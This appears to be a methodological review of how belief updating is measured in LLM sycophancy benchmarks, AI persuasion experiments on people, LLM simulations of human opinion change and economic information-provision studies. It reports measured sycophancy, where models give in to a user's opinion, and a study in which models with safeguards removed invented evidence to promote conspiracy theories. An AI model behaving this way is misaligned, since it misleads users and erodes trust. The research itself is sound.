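In SycEval, the user sometimes objected after the model answered and sometimes stated an opinion before it answered. On the mathematics questions, sycophancy was 61.8% when the opinion came first and 56.5% when the objection came after the answer. Fanous and colleagues attributed the difference to timing.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed another difference between the conditions. A user who gives an opinion before the model answers has to name an answer, for example by asking why the answer is B. In the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of objection, a user who objected after the model answered said only that it was wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a version in which the later objection also named an answer. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the one assigned to the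 user.

| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of speaking first, with an answer always named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In every case, models followed an objection more often when it named an answer. In the free-form test of Llama, naming an answer raised the rate by 49.5 points for the simplest objection and 47.5 for the next, but by only about 5 for the two strongest, which had already named an answer in the original design. This is good evidence that naming an answer caused the difference.

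When both versions named an answer, the timing result reversed in three of the five cases, where the models followed the user less when the opinion came first. Random variation probably doesn't explain the reversal. A model given the opinion first has no earlier answer to stick to, so random variation should make it match the user more often, especially on questions where its first answer was wrong and the user's is right.

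But two of the three reversals came from the same model, and all the models were small. Gupta and colleagues don't claim to have calculated how much of SycEval's 5-point gap came from naming, because Fanous and colleagues tested larger commercial models and combined all four levels of objection.

Increased sycophancy also explains only part of the naming effect. Another part is mechanical, because a model that changes its answer to a multiple-choice question may choose any other option, and only one counts as following. Naming the right answer can also help the model identify it. In the multiple-choice test of Qwen3-4B, naming raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 42.4% and lowered the share of right answers lost from 2.0% to 1.0%. For Llama, in contrast, naming raised the share of right answers lost from 29.3% to 59.2%.

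Huang and Zhang found a related pattern in much stronger models. They compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who challenged the answer without stating one. Models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge moved it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. The two kinds of objection also differed in other ways, including how confident the user sounded, so stating an opinion may not be the whole explanation. Still, a benchmark that used only one kind could easily pick the wrong model as the more sycophantic.

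The placement of a formatting instruction can also change how often a model gives in. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to answer with only a letter out of the objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made Qwen2.5-3B give in more often, by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3-4B less often, by 7.8. The difference between the models was significant (p = 0.0059), but not after the strictest correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

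### When a flip rate hides yielding

To make results repeatable, researchers often use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. If the answer is a single letter and the model would give in 20% of the time when sampled, its most probable answer is still the original one, so the measured rate under greedy decoding is 0%. The measured rate is also 0% for a model that would give in 45% of the time, but 100% for one that would give in 55% of the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore sampled 20 responses to each question and recorded the proportion in which the model gave in.

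Greedy decoding removes most of the random flips. The model in the example would answer all 1,000 questions correctly both times, because it is right more than half the time on each. But it would look perfectly certain of its answers to the 500 hard questions, and the effect of even strong pressure might not show in them.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much a user's suggestion reduces the model's lead for its own answer:

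push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

If the lead falls from 80 points to 10, the push is 70 points, but the answer doesn't change. If it falls from 5 points to −5, the answer flips after a push of only 10. Counting flips would therefore rank the smaller push above the larger one.

### Treating the user's opinion as evidence

None of these measures says how far a model should move when a user disagrees. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, addressed this with questions that often have no certain answer, such as whether an action is moral or how an unfinished conversation will end. They asked each model for its own prior, and then for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. Writing X for the outcome and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule gives the posterior that the model's own numbers imply:

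Bayesian posterior = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

For example, a model might estimate a 40% chance that two negotiators reach a deal. It might also estimate that both are willing to compromise in 60% of the cases that end in a deal and 20% of those that don't. If the model is told that both are willing to compromise, it should raise its estimate of the chance of a deal to 67%.

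The researchers asked for the model's actual posterior in three ways. One version gave only the evidence. Another said that a named person, such as someone called Anna, believed the outcome would occur because of that evidence. In the last version the user said "I believe" instead. A sensible model might move somewhat towards Anna's opinion, since other people's opinions can be informative. Atwell and colleagues therefore treat only the extra movement towards the user as specifically sycophantic:

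user effect = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the other person's opinion

This compares two posteriors, so noise in the recorded prior doesn't affect it. The table gives the results in log-odds. If a model would otherwise answer 50%, a user effect of 1.16 moves its answer to 76%, and an effect of 0.08 moves it to 52%.

| Model | Effect of another person's opinion, asked once | User effect, asked once | User effect, asked five times |
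|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Every user effect was positive and statistically significant, but small in the two commercial models. GPT-4o mini moved about four-fifths as much when the opinion came from somebody else as when it came from the user. The weakest model's result fell by more than two-thirds when the researchers asked it five times with some randomness instead of once with greedy decoding.

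The comparison between the user and the other person is the cleanest part of the design, because the two versions are otherwise worded the same. In the version without an opinion, the model had to suppose that the evidence was known to be true, whereas in the others the evidence appeared only as somebody's reason for a belief. A model could reasonably give the evidence less weight when it was presented this way, which might explain why another person's support slightly lowered the estimates of the two Llama models.

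#### Measuring the error against Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether opinions made the models less rational. They calculated the typical distance between the stated and Bayesian posteriors (the root mean square error), and subtracted the error without an opinion from the error with one. The Bayesian posterior includes the evidence but not the opinion, so a model that sensibly gave the opinion some weight could appear less rational.

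When the six models were asked once, the user's opinion changed their overall error only slightly, by between −0.03 and +0.06. The researchers then looked at cases where a model's posterior was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further. The error increased in these cases, and it usually fell when the posterior had been too low. The increase follows from how the researchers chose the cases, though they present this as a finding about how sycophancy affects rationality. If the Bayesian answer is 60%, moving from 70% to 80% must increase the error, and moving from 50% to 60% must reduce it.

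Noise makes the error hard to interpret because the Bayesian posterior depends on three of the model's own estimates. In the negotiation example, if the model's estimate of the chance of compromise without a deal had been 10% instead of 20%, the Bayesian posterior would be 80% instead of 67%. Large errors from this noise can also hide the effect of a user's opinion. If a model's typical error is 30 points and the opinion moves every answer by 10 points in a direction unrelated to the existing errors, the typical error rises only to 31.6 points.

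Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% also cause problems. Atwell and colleagues allowed any probability from 0% to 100%, including both endpoints. In 6.3% of cases, the model's numbers implied that the evidence was impossible, so Bayes' rule gave no result and they dropped the case. On average, 16.7% of the Bayesian posteriors were exactly 0% or 100%. When the Bayesian posterior is 100%, any movement towards a user who expects the outcome counts as an improvement, however sycophantic it is. Adjusting the models' priors to match known outcomes reduced the share of posteriors at 0% or 100% to 4.9%, which suggests that overconfident priors had caused most of them.

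The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most Bayesian answers. When the model was asked once, its user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of another person's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The user effect fell partly because other people's opinions now influenced the model's answers more, so a low user effect doesn't mean that opinions have little influence on a model.

### Starting neutral or already committed

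A model's starting position also affects how persuasive its opponent appears. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who debated 13 other models in Portuguese on topics such as abortion and Brazil's economy. After five rounds, a judge model decided whether the tested model agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

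The researchers found each model's starting position through a debate in which the simulated user took no side. In new debates, the user argued against the model's starting opinion, or for each side if the model had started neutral. Three models of different ability played the user. The table shows how often the model under test ended on the user's side.

| Model playing the user | Started neutral | Started committed |
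|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |

Haiku seemed almost as persuasive as Opus against neutral models, but it did no better against committed ones than Sabiazinho-4, the weakest of the three. The gap between the strongest and weakest persuaders was 6.3 points from a neutral start and 12.4 points from a committed one. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that argument quality matters mainly when the persuader has to overcome an existing opinion, and that tests on neutral models understate the advantage of stronger persuaders.

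This could happen even if each persuader shifted the log-odds by the same amount from every starting belief. Suppose the judge records agreement once a belief passes 60%, and a strong persuader adds 1.5 to the log-odds while a weak one adds 1.0. From 50%, they raise the belief to 82% and 73%, so both succeed. From 30%, they raise it to 66% and 54%, and only the strong one succeeds. From 10%, both fail. A test can tell the two apart only if it starts from a belief that the strong persuader alone can raise past 60%.

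A ceiling effect also exaggerates the contrast. The gap between Opus and Sabiazinho-4 was 6.3 points from a neutral start and 12.4 from a committed one, but the two gaps are much closer in log-odds, at 0.40 and 0.55. The samples were also modest, with 110 debates per persuader from neutral starts and about 200 from committed ones. If every debate were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two gaps would run from about −8 to +20 points, so the gaps may not differ.

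The starting positions were noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 debates twice with identical settings, the judge's verdict was the same in only 79.1% of the pairs. Some models recorded as neutral would probably have taken a side in another debate with the same impartial user. If such a model usually agreed with the claim, its agreement with a user who argued for the claim would be counted as persuasion. Some models recorded as committed would probably have been neutral in another debate, and so were easier to persuade than their label suggested.

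The two groups also contained different combinations of models and topics, because the researchers sorted them by the positions the models happened to take. When committed, three of the 13 models changed sides in only 6% to 27% of debates, whichever of the three persuaders they faced. The lower success rates against committed models may therefore partly reflect which models tend to take a position, not only how hard it is to change a model's position.

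## Persuasion studies: people chosen for a belief and simulated people given one

In persuasion experiments on people, participants usually start with their own beliefs, but researchers often choose them because of those beliefs. A study of how to talk people out of conspiracy theories, for example, needs people who believe one. If the belief measurements are noisy, the average recorded belief of people chosen this way falls when researchers ask again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

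Suppose a large group of people rate a claim from 0 to 100, and their ratings behave like the doctors' risk estimates earlier, with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of about 22.4 and a reliability of 0.8. A researcher keeps only the people who give a rating above 50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average in its upper half is 0.798 standard deviations above the mean:

average first rating = 50 + 0.798 × 22.36 = 67.8

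Only 80% of that distance from the mean reflects real belief, so the same people give a lower average the second time:

average second rating = 50 + 0.8 × 17.84 = 64.3

The group seems to have lost 3.6 points of belief, or about 5%. With a cutoff of 75 instead of 50, the average would fall twice as far, from 86.2 to 79.0.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the design that many later studies have used. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. They randomly assigned the rest either to a three-round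 conversation in which the model argued against their theory or to a conversation with it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

Belief in the theory fell by 21.4% in the first study and 19.4% in the second, compared with 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups. After adjustment for starting belief, the conversation lowered ratings by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than the control conversation did.

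Participants were randomly assigned to argue with the model or to a control group, so selection and noise affected both groups equally on average. Subtracting the control group's change therefore removes the fall caused by selection. That fall was small here, probably because the cutoff excluded few people. Of those who had described a suitable theory, it excluded about 7% in the first study and 12% in the second. In the calculation above, excluding the lowest 12% of ratings instead of the lowest half would produce a fall of only about 1 point.

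The selection effect appears to have been larger in another part of the first study, where participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. In the control group, ratings rose by 1.64 points on average over all the theories but fell by 3.32 points on those a participant had initially rated above 50, so ratings of the other theories must have risen. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, although Costello, Pennycook and Rand don't discuss it as the cause. Among people who had argued with the model, ratings of the theories they had initially believed fell by 9.39 points. About a third of that fall also occurred in the control group, whose members had talked about something else, so without a control group a reader might have credited the conversation with all of it.

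The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended. This is good evidence that the effect lasted, but only because the study had a control group. People chosen for an extreme first rating regress toward the mean at the second rating and then stay there on average, so a fall caused by selection would last just as long.

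*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories about events that are still developing. A control group matters even more here, because news can change people's beliefs between two ratings regardless of what happens in the conversation.

### Comparing weak and strong believers

Even with a control group, it is harder to tell which believers changed their minds most, but comparing people in the two groups who gave the same starting rating removes regression to the mean. Costello, Pennycook and Rand made this comparison and found a U-shaped relation between starting belief and the effect of the conversation, though it explained only an extra 0.2% of the variation. They conclude that the conversation worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

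However, some of the people who give a rating of 100 are less certain than that. In the example above, people who report 60 and 100 have real beliefs that average 58 and 90, so the two groups differ by 32 points instead of 40. If the conversation's real effect shrank by 2 points for every additional 10 points of belief, the measured effects in these groups would differ by 6.4 points instead of 8. Noise therefore makes the effect look more uniform across starting beliefs than it is. The control group can't correct this, because its starting ratings are just as noisy.

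The ends of the scale make comparisons between believers even harder. Evidence that divides the odds by three would lower a Bayesian's belief from 60% to 33%, but from 95% only to 86%. The weak believer loses 44% of the starting belief and the strong believer 9%, though both gave the evidence the same weight. A reduction of about 20% is a reasonable summary of the whole group, but comparing such percentages between weak and strong believers would be misleading.

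Some of the evidence about entrenched believers doesn't depend on the starting rating. Participants also reported how important the theory was to their view of the world. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation did, which was smaller than the average effect but statistically significant.

### Starting from uncertainty

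A later experiment recruited people who were unsure, which avoided comparing believers with sceptics. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it, and analysed results for 3,996 people. In most versions, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

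| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.5 | −6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 | −9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 | +2.4 |

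A seventh version used GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory when instructed to promote it. Belief fell by 14 points in the group the model was supposed to convince.

The study had no group with a neutral conversation. The researchers justify this by pointing out that beliefs hardly changed in earlier control groups. But people in those groups had passed a different cutoff, so their ratings might drift by a different amount. Any drift would affect the last two columns of the table differently. If ratings rise by 1 point on their own, the effect of arguing for a theory looks 1 point larger and the effect of arguing against it looks 1 point smaller, so the sum stays the same but the difference changes by 2 points.

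A cutoff on both sides keeps this drift small but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the ratings had averaged 60 without the cutoff, with the same spread and reliability as before. People between 25 and 75 would then average 53.5, and their second ratings would average 54.8 without any persuasion. This 1.3-point rise would inflate the measured effect of arguments for the theory and shrink that of arguments against it, giving the arguments for it an apparent advantage of 2.6 points. The evidence that models can move people in both directions is therefore still very strong, but the finding that the unrestricted GPT-4o was about equally good at both could be off by a few points.

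The limits of the scale also complicate another of the study's findings. With the safeguards removed from GPT-4o, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of belief. But nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by that much. If starting ratings were spread evenly from 35 to 75, which would roughly match the reported average of 55 and standard deviation of 11.4, 37.5% of people would have too little room to rise that far, and only 12.5% would have too little room to fall that far. Among people with enough room, about 18% would have moved by at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against the theory and 11% when it argued for it, so the scale would explain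 part of the gap but not all of it.

### When the first answer decides the persuader's side

Some experiments accept people with any starting belief and have a model argue the opposite side. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants rated claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." GPT-5 supported the claim if a participant's rating was 50 or lower, and opposed it otherwise. The researchers counted any movement towards GPT-5's side as persuasion.

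In an unselected group, regression to the mean lowers high ratings and raises low ones, so it cancels out of the average change. Under this rule, however, both movements count as persuasion. With the same spread and reliability as in the first example, participants would seem to move 3.6 points towards the persuader even if they heard no arguments.

People in the study's control group rated one claim but discussed an unrelated topic. Those who discussed the claim itself moved significantly further towards GPT-5's side, whether they typed or spoke and whether the claim was a standard one or about a decision in their own lives. However, the reported totals imply that the control group had only nine people, so it gives a very rough estimate of how far ratings would have moved without that discussion.

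### People given values to act on

Researchers can also assign views to human participants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tried to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about their effects. In one experiment, the researchers told the other player what to value, for instance to like the safety of language models, dislike fast development and be indifferent to public trust. In another, the players kept their own values, which the researchers inferred from a survey.

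Each player made an initial choice before the conversation. The researchers dropped the game if this wasn't the best choice according to the player's values, which were either assigned or inferred from a survey. They dropped 182 of the 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of the 370 with the players' own values. Initial choices matched the values in only 50% and 39% of these games, respectively, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Assigning values did not ensure that people acted on them, and the survey predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.

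Some of the remaining games may have passed the check by luck. As an extreme case, suppose everyone who did not act on the expected values chose at random. Lucky guesses would then make up about half of the remaining games with assigned values and three-quarters of those with the players' own values. If these players guessed again at the end, they would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time, so the success rates would be about 16% and 26%, respectively, without any persuasion. Real players probably had reasons for their choices, so the true figures may be lower. But the study's 7.5% benchmark for chance came from revealing random facts to a simulated player that never guessed, so it isn't a good estimate of how often people would have switched without persuasion.

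This problem affects the success rates much more than the comparison between persuaders, because all of them faced players selected in the same way. When persuaders could see the other player's values and knowledge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 66% of the games with assigned values, compared with 35% for human persuaders. With the players' own values, the rates were 94% and 54%, though o3's rate came from only 18 games.

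### Simulating a particular person

Researchers also use language models in place of human participants, for example to study how opinions spread on social media. In most of the experiments described so far, an imposed prior was a doubtful substitute for the subject's own belief. But when a model simulates a person, the model's own belief is the wrong starting point, and the experimenter can improve the simulation by supplying that person's belief.

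Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Participants answered on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments on each topic, and answered again. Six models then simulated each participant's second answer, given the same comments and the participant's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

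| Model | Average difference, human minus model | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after correcting for the six tests, so the other five models showed no clear bias in either direction. This is a weak standard because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average difference, but its individual answers were off by an average of 0.82 points on a scale 4 points wide.

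Gemini's results for universal basic income show how such errors can cancel. When the statement supported a basic income, the simulated participants' support fell by 0.54 points, but when the statement opposed it, support fell by only 0.05. Real participants' support fell by similar amounts in both versions, 0.43 and 0.36. Gemini overstated the first change and understated the second, so the average over both looks more accurate than either result alone.

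Knowing the first answer also makes the task easier, because people often kept their view after reading the comments. A simulator that just repeated the first answer would often have been right. By comparison, removing the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference to accuracy in the three models tested without them.

The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Most also gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. The models failed to predict which comments a participant would find most convincing, with average rank correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. But participants disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so even a good simulator might have struggled to predict their rankings.

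#### Starting beliefs that the model generates

Pohl and colleagues also asked the models to infer each participant's first answer from the other information and then update it. None of the six models reproduced the range of human starting views, and all six models' final answers differed significantly from the participants'.

They interpret this as a failure to produce realistic updates, but the test compared final answers, which also depend on the model's starting belief. For example, a participant might move from "strongly agree" to "agree" while the model simulates a move from "neutral" to "disagree." The simulated change is correct, but the final answer is off by two steps. The result is strong evidence that the models need real starting beliefs, but it doesn't show that they update worse from invented ones.

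Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, found similar problems when 12 models each simulated 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel. Ten of the 12 models generated starting beliefs that differed significantly from the human ones. After seeing other people's answers, the models also tended to change their beliefs more than the real participants had.

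Poor starting beliefs may have caused part of this extra movement, since a model that starts further from the group has further to move towards it. But Pohl and colleagues found that models changed their answers too often even when given the real starting belief, so poor starting beliefs can't explain all of it.

Proma and colleagues also conclude that models conform more than people do. Their measure was the correlation between two quantities:

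distance to the group = others' average belief − starting belief

update = final belief − starting belief

The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models. Because both quantities subtract the starting belief, noise in that belief creates a positive correlation even if nobody is influenced. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and each person sees the average of five others' ratings and then gives a second rating with new, independent noise. The correlation would be 0.29 without any social influence, almost as high as the human result. The real artifact was probably smaller, because people could remember their first answers and models could see theirs. But a model could still appear more conformist than people just because its first answers were noisier.

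### Simulation drift

Simulations of social media usually run for many rounds. In each round, the simulated users read messages, update their beliefs and write new messages, so the final belief from one round becomes the starting belief for the next. Pohl and colleagues warn of *simulation drift*, in which beliefs could move further from realistic values each round, even if the simulation began with real people's views. They tested only one round, so they inferred this drift from their results and did not observe it.

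A small error can become large if it is in the same direction every round. If each round left beliefs 90% as far from neutral as real people's would be, then after ten rounds they would be 35% as far (0.9 to the tenth power). Errors in random directions would add up more slowly because some would cancel out.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports experiments that ran for ten rounds. The researchers placed copies of a model in networks of 18 to 42 agents and gave each agent a starting belief about a policy. One agent, or two agents on opposite sides, tried to persuade the rest. After every round, the researchers measured each agent's belief and rewrote its role description to match, so any shift away from the assigned belief became part of the next imposed prior.

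They had also measured each model's *default opinion*, the belief it reported about the policy without a role or any messages. With one persuader, average beliefs generally moved away from the default and towards the persuader's side. With two opposing persuaders, they ended much closer to the default, as one would expect if opposing arguments roughly cancel out and the assigned beliefs gradually give way to the model's own. Someone who judged the two persuaders by the final beliefs might therefore credit whichever one argued for the model's default opinion. The study did not compare these results with human data, so it can't show whether people would behave differently.

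Scale limits may also have affected the comparison between networks. In the densest network, 22% to 52% of agents moved at least 10 points towards a single persuader, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. The researchers based each agent's starting belief on its position. Agents closest to the persuader started at 90%, so they had to reach 100% to count as having moved. Network density may still matter, but the researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't separate an agent's position from its starting belief.

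### Simulated targets and the ranking of persuaders

Researchers can also use simulated people as targets to find out which model is most persuasive, but the choice of target can reverse the answer. Moore, Cooper and colleagues compared how often humans and o3 persuaded a simple program and how often they persuaded real people. The table gives success rates when the persuader could not see the target's values or knowledge.

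| Target | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules | 29% | 6% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% |

The program never volunteered information, and it changed its choice only if the facts it had learned made another proposal strictly better. Human persuaders asked it more questions and revealed fewer facts than o3 did. When the targets were people, o3 was at least as successful as the human persuaders, although its leads in the last two rows weren't statistically significant. A test that used only the program would have greatly underestimated o3's ability to persuade people.

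Moore, Goodman and colleagues found that simulated people can also be far too easy to persuade. They compared three kinds of target. The first was an ordinary language model given a starting belief, and the second was a language model also given a description of related beliefs. The third was a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs with explicit probabilities. A language model broke each message into separate claims, and fixed rules then updated the probabilities in the network.

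To test the targets, the researchers created a deliberately poor persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. They compared its repetition with arguments from GPT-5 and later ranked the persuader against five advanced models.

| Simulated target | Gap between arguing for and against, in points | Extra movement from repetition compared with GPT-5, in points | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
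|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 15.4 | +7.6 | 2nd |
| Language model with related beliefs | 23.6 | +9.8 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 7.7 | −6.9 | 6th |

The gap in the second column suggests that the language models only partly adopted their assigned beliefs. In one case, the researchers assigned the model with related beliefs a 1% belief that people convicted of serious crimes should regain the right to vote. After GPT-5 argued in favour, the model's belief rose to 93%. When they assigned it a 99% belief and GPT-5 argued against, its belief stayed at 99%. If the model's default opinion strongly favoured voting rights, GPT-5 may have succeeded in the first case mainly by letting the model return to that opinion.

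The repetition contains no argument, so it works almost like a no-evidence control. If it moves a target a long way, the quality of the persuasion can't explain most of that movement. But partial adoption alone doesn't explain why GPT-5's arguments sometimes had less effect than repetition. In a debate about internet censorship, repetition moved the ordinary language model by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 1 point from the same starting belief. The ordinary model may have treated the bare statement as an instruction about what to believe.

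The Bayesian network produced a more plausible ranking of the persuaders, but partly because the researchers had designed it to respond to the strength of individual claims. A language model judge rated the Bayesian network's conversations about as humanlike as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100), while the other two targets scored about 64. When the researchers tried to reproduce the belief changes of specific people, all three targets had almost the same error, between 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human participants talked only to GPT-5, so there is no human ranking of the six persuaders to compare with the simulated ones.

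## Designs that separate an update from an artifact

Many of the artifacts described so far also appear in people and models that receive no evidence. A researcher can therefore measure them by asking all subjects for a second answer but giving the evidence to only a randomly chosen half. This design is standard in economic research on expectations about inflation, house prices and earnings.

### Information-provision experiments

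In an *information-provision experiment*, researchers ask people for a prior, show a randomly chosen group a true piece of information, and ask everyone for their belief again. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart found in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (2023) that leading economics journals were publishing many more of these experiments a year by 2020 than in 2010.

*Survey Experiments on Economic Expectations* (Fuster and Zafar, 2022) explains that comparing the average posteriors of the informed and uninformed groups is not enough to show whether people updated. Suppose half of each group expects 2% inflation, the other half expects 6%, and the informed group sees a forecast of 4%. If everyone who sees the forecast adopts it, their average is still 4%, the same as in the uninformed group, so the researcher needs their priors to detect the change.

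#### What the control group corrects

One way to use the priors is to fit this equation to both groups together:

posterior = a + b × prior + c × treated + d × (treated × prior)

Here "treated" is 1 for people who saw the information and 0 for the control group. The slope of the posterior against the prior is b in the control group and b + d in the treated group.

Suppose the slope is 0.8 in the control group and 0.5 in the treated group. The control group's slope is below 1 even though its members learned nothing. If noise in the priors caused this, the same noise also lowered the treated group's slope. A researcher who looked only at the treated group, where people kept half of any difference between their priors, might then conclude that they gave the information a weight of 0.5, which would be too high.

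To separate the two effects, let λ be the weight that people give the information:

new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + λ × information

control slope = reliability

treated slope = reliability × (1 − λ)

Dividing one slope by the other removes the reliability:

λ = 1 − treated slope / control slope = 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375

Economists usually relate the update to the *perception gap*, which is the information minus the prior. They call the extra slope in the treated group the *learning rate*. In the example, the update rises by 0.2 points per point of perception gap in the control group and by 0.5 in the treated group, so the learning rate is 0.3. Haaland and colleagues consider it essential to include the control group's slope, because people may move towards the information without seeing it, for example by thinking harder the second time or correcting a typing error.

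Subtracting the control slope prevents noise from producing an apparent learning rate when nobody learned. If people did learn, the result is still too low, because it equals the true learning rate, λ, times the reliability. Haaland and colleagues cite a learning rate of 0.18 for people who saw past house prices and forecast future ones. If the reliability in that study was 0.8, the true rate was about 0.23.

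#### When the correction works

The calculation assumes that the prior's noise carries over to the second answer equally in both groups. Suppose people in the control group partly repeat their first number from memory, which raises their slope to 0.9, while the information makes the treated group think again from scratch. The formula would then give 0.44 instead of 0.375.

The information must also be unrelated to the prior, as it is when everyone sees the same figure. If people with high priors receive higher figures, posteriors stay further apart and the estimate of λ is too small. The method assumes that the weight doesn't depend on the prior, which is doubtful near the ends of a scale. If the control slope is close to zero, a small error in it can change the estimate greatly.

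The choice of control group matters too. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, used a similar regression on the errors in people's beliefs. The slopes in its comparison group were 0.78 and 0.81 in two versions of the analysis. The slopes in the other groups were 0.16 to 0.50 lower, including in some groups listed as not having received the information. A lower slope alone therefore doesn't establish that people learned from the information.

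The formula for λ suits information that is an estimate of the quantity in question, such as an inflation forecast, but not a medical test result. A Bayesian adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prior after a positive test, so on that scale the two groups have equal slopes and λ is zero, even though the treated group has learned something. The researcher should instead compare the average log-odds of treated and untreated subjects with the same prior.

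### Giving both groups information

Some experiments give both groups information but make it different. Haaland and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Roth and Wohlfart, who showed half of their participants a recession forecast from the most optimistic professional forecaster and the other half one from the most pessimistic. The average weight on the information is then:

weight = difference in average posteriors / difference between the forecasts

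If the forecasts were 5% and 35% and the two groups' posteriors differed by 9 points, the weight would be 9/30, or 0.3. The prior doesn't appear in this formula, so noise in it can't bias the result. Any surprise or extra attention from receiving a forecast should also be similar in both groups. But the researcher needs two honest sources that disagree, and the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without any information.

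This formula is also the anchoring index, calculated from averages, so we can't use it to tell whether people learned from a forecast or were merely pulled towards a number. One solution is to show another group an irrelevant number. Fuster and Zafar describe a study of inflation expectations in which Coibion and colleagues told some people the rate of population growth, which had very little effect on their answers.

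Another solution is to ask again later, since Haaland and colleagues regard numerical anchoring as short-lived. In the recession study, the learning rate fell from 0.32 to 0.13 after two weeks. The remaining 0.13 is probably real learning, but the decline could have been anchoring wearing off or people forgetting the information.

### Which people count most

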